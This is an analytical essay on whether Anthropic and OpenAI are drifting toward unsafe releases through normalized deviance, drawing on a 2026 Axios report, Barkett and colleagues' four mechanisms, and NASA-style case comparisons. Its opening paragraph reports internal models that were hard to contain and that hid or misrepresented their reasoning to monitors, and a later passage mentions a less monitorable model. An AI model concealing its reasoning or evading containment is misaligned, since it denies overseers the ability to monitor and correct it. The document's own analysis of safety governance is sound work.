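*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.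 Several employees said executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests. It also pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

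The employees were talking about models that neither company had released, so their fears do not contradict a published conclusion that some other, weaker model is safe enough. This is therefore not a clear failure of the fourth check. If executives are holding the stronger models back for the same reasons, staff and management partly agree. The complaint that executives are out of touch is more relevant, because executives are the operative members for a release. It resembles what NASA's engineers said about their managers' estimates of the risk.

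Two dozen sources are also a small and self-selected group. WDBO reported that another employee, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned in September over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. The researcher gave up a job, which is good evidence of sincerity but not of how many colleagues agreed. A better check would be an anonymous poll before each release, asking everyone who worked on the assessment how likely they think it is to be wrong. The company could then publish the spread of answers next to its conclusion.

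### Whether AI companies are normalizing deviance

Barkett and colleagues think the organizations building AI may be drifting toward failure in the way Vaughan described at NASA. They identify four mechanisms. Competition forces people who urge caution to prove their case. Each release without a catastrophe makes the next one seem safer. Warnings from safety researchers may not reach or influence the people making decisions. And the companies define, conduct and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing's employees did a large part of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw.

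In its August report, Anthropic gives experience with its earlier models as one of four reasons to think that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its current ones. This is a clear example of the second mechanism. But past experience is evidence, and relying on it would be a mistake only if the company treated a good record as proof. Anthropic also warns in the same report that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

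The argument is weaker as a prediction. It rests on Challenger, the 737 MAX and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators were used to handling small faults informally and misread the reactor when a valve stuck open. Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and admit that the cases cannot establish how often the mechanisms end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of normalized deviance in each of five industries. But if normalized deviance is that common, many organizations must have it without suffering a disaster, so finding it at an AI company would do little to predict one. Baron made a similar point about the symptoms of groupthink.

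The theory's proponents claim that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward lower standards. This is true, but it creates another problem, because careless safety work then counts as evidence for the theory while careful work never counts against it. The proponents do propose a test that could support the theory or count against it. If a company is learning, it should revise its policy in response to new information about safety. If it is normalizing deviance, or coming to accept departures from its own standards, its revisions should follow competitive events and make the policy more permissive over time.

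Anthropic's changes in 2026 give a mixed result. The February revision and the new biology threshold were more permissive, while the trust's new powers and the higher estimate of misalignment risk were more cautious. The timing is hard to interpret because a powerful new model both affects competition and provides new safety information. The direction of the changes over several years will be more informative, particularly if outsiders classify each revision without knowing which company made it or when.

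Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI also differs from NASA because people in the field already study these failures and write about them constantly. They doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures remain. Most practically, they propose that each generation of models should need its own evidence of safety, and that the people who can halt a release should not answer to those who want to ship it.

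### Disclosures, and the critics' own motives

A self-deceived company would be unlikely to publish much that undermines the conclusion it prefers. Anthropic disclosed the unfiltered contractor exchanges, the problems in its biology exercise and its growing doubts about CB-2. OpenAI disclosed that it had missed warnings before the July 2026 breach, and described its Astra model as less monitorable. Such admissions are more credible because plaintiffs can use a company's written findings against it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* called the August report a moderately positive update overall. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

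General warnings about AI are weaker evidence than these admissions because they carry little risk for a company. Barkett and colleagues note that talk about safety is part of some developers' commercial identity. Even disclosures that could hurt a company do not rule out self-deception, because it can report each fault honestly and still judge the combined risk too leniently. NASA, for example, recorded its damaged seals in detail and kept flying.

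Critics have motives too. Alarming commentary attracts readers, a reviewer who depends on a company for access has a reason to be gentle, and someone who has resigned in protest would like to have been right. Readers can test critics the same way they test developers, by checking whether their conclusions ever go against their interests. Mowshowitz and METR do fairly well on this test, because both agreed with some of Anthropic's judgments and rejected others.

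Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's conclusion on biology, and METR accepted that the risk from automated research was low, but each thought that Anthropic's models had, or might have, crossed a threshold the company said they had not. If Anthropic is deceiving itself, it is most likely doing so when it judges whether its models have crossed its own thresholds, which is also where an unwelcome answer could oblige it to act.
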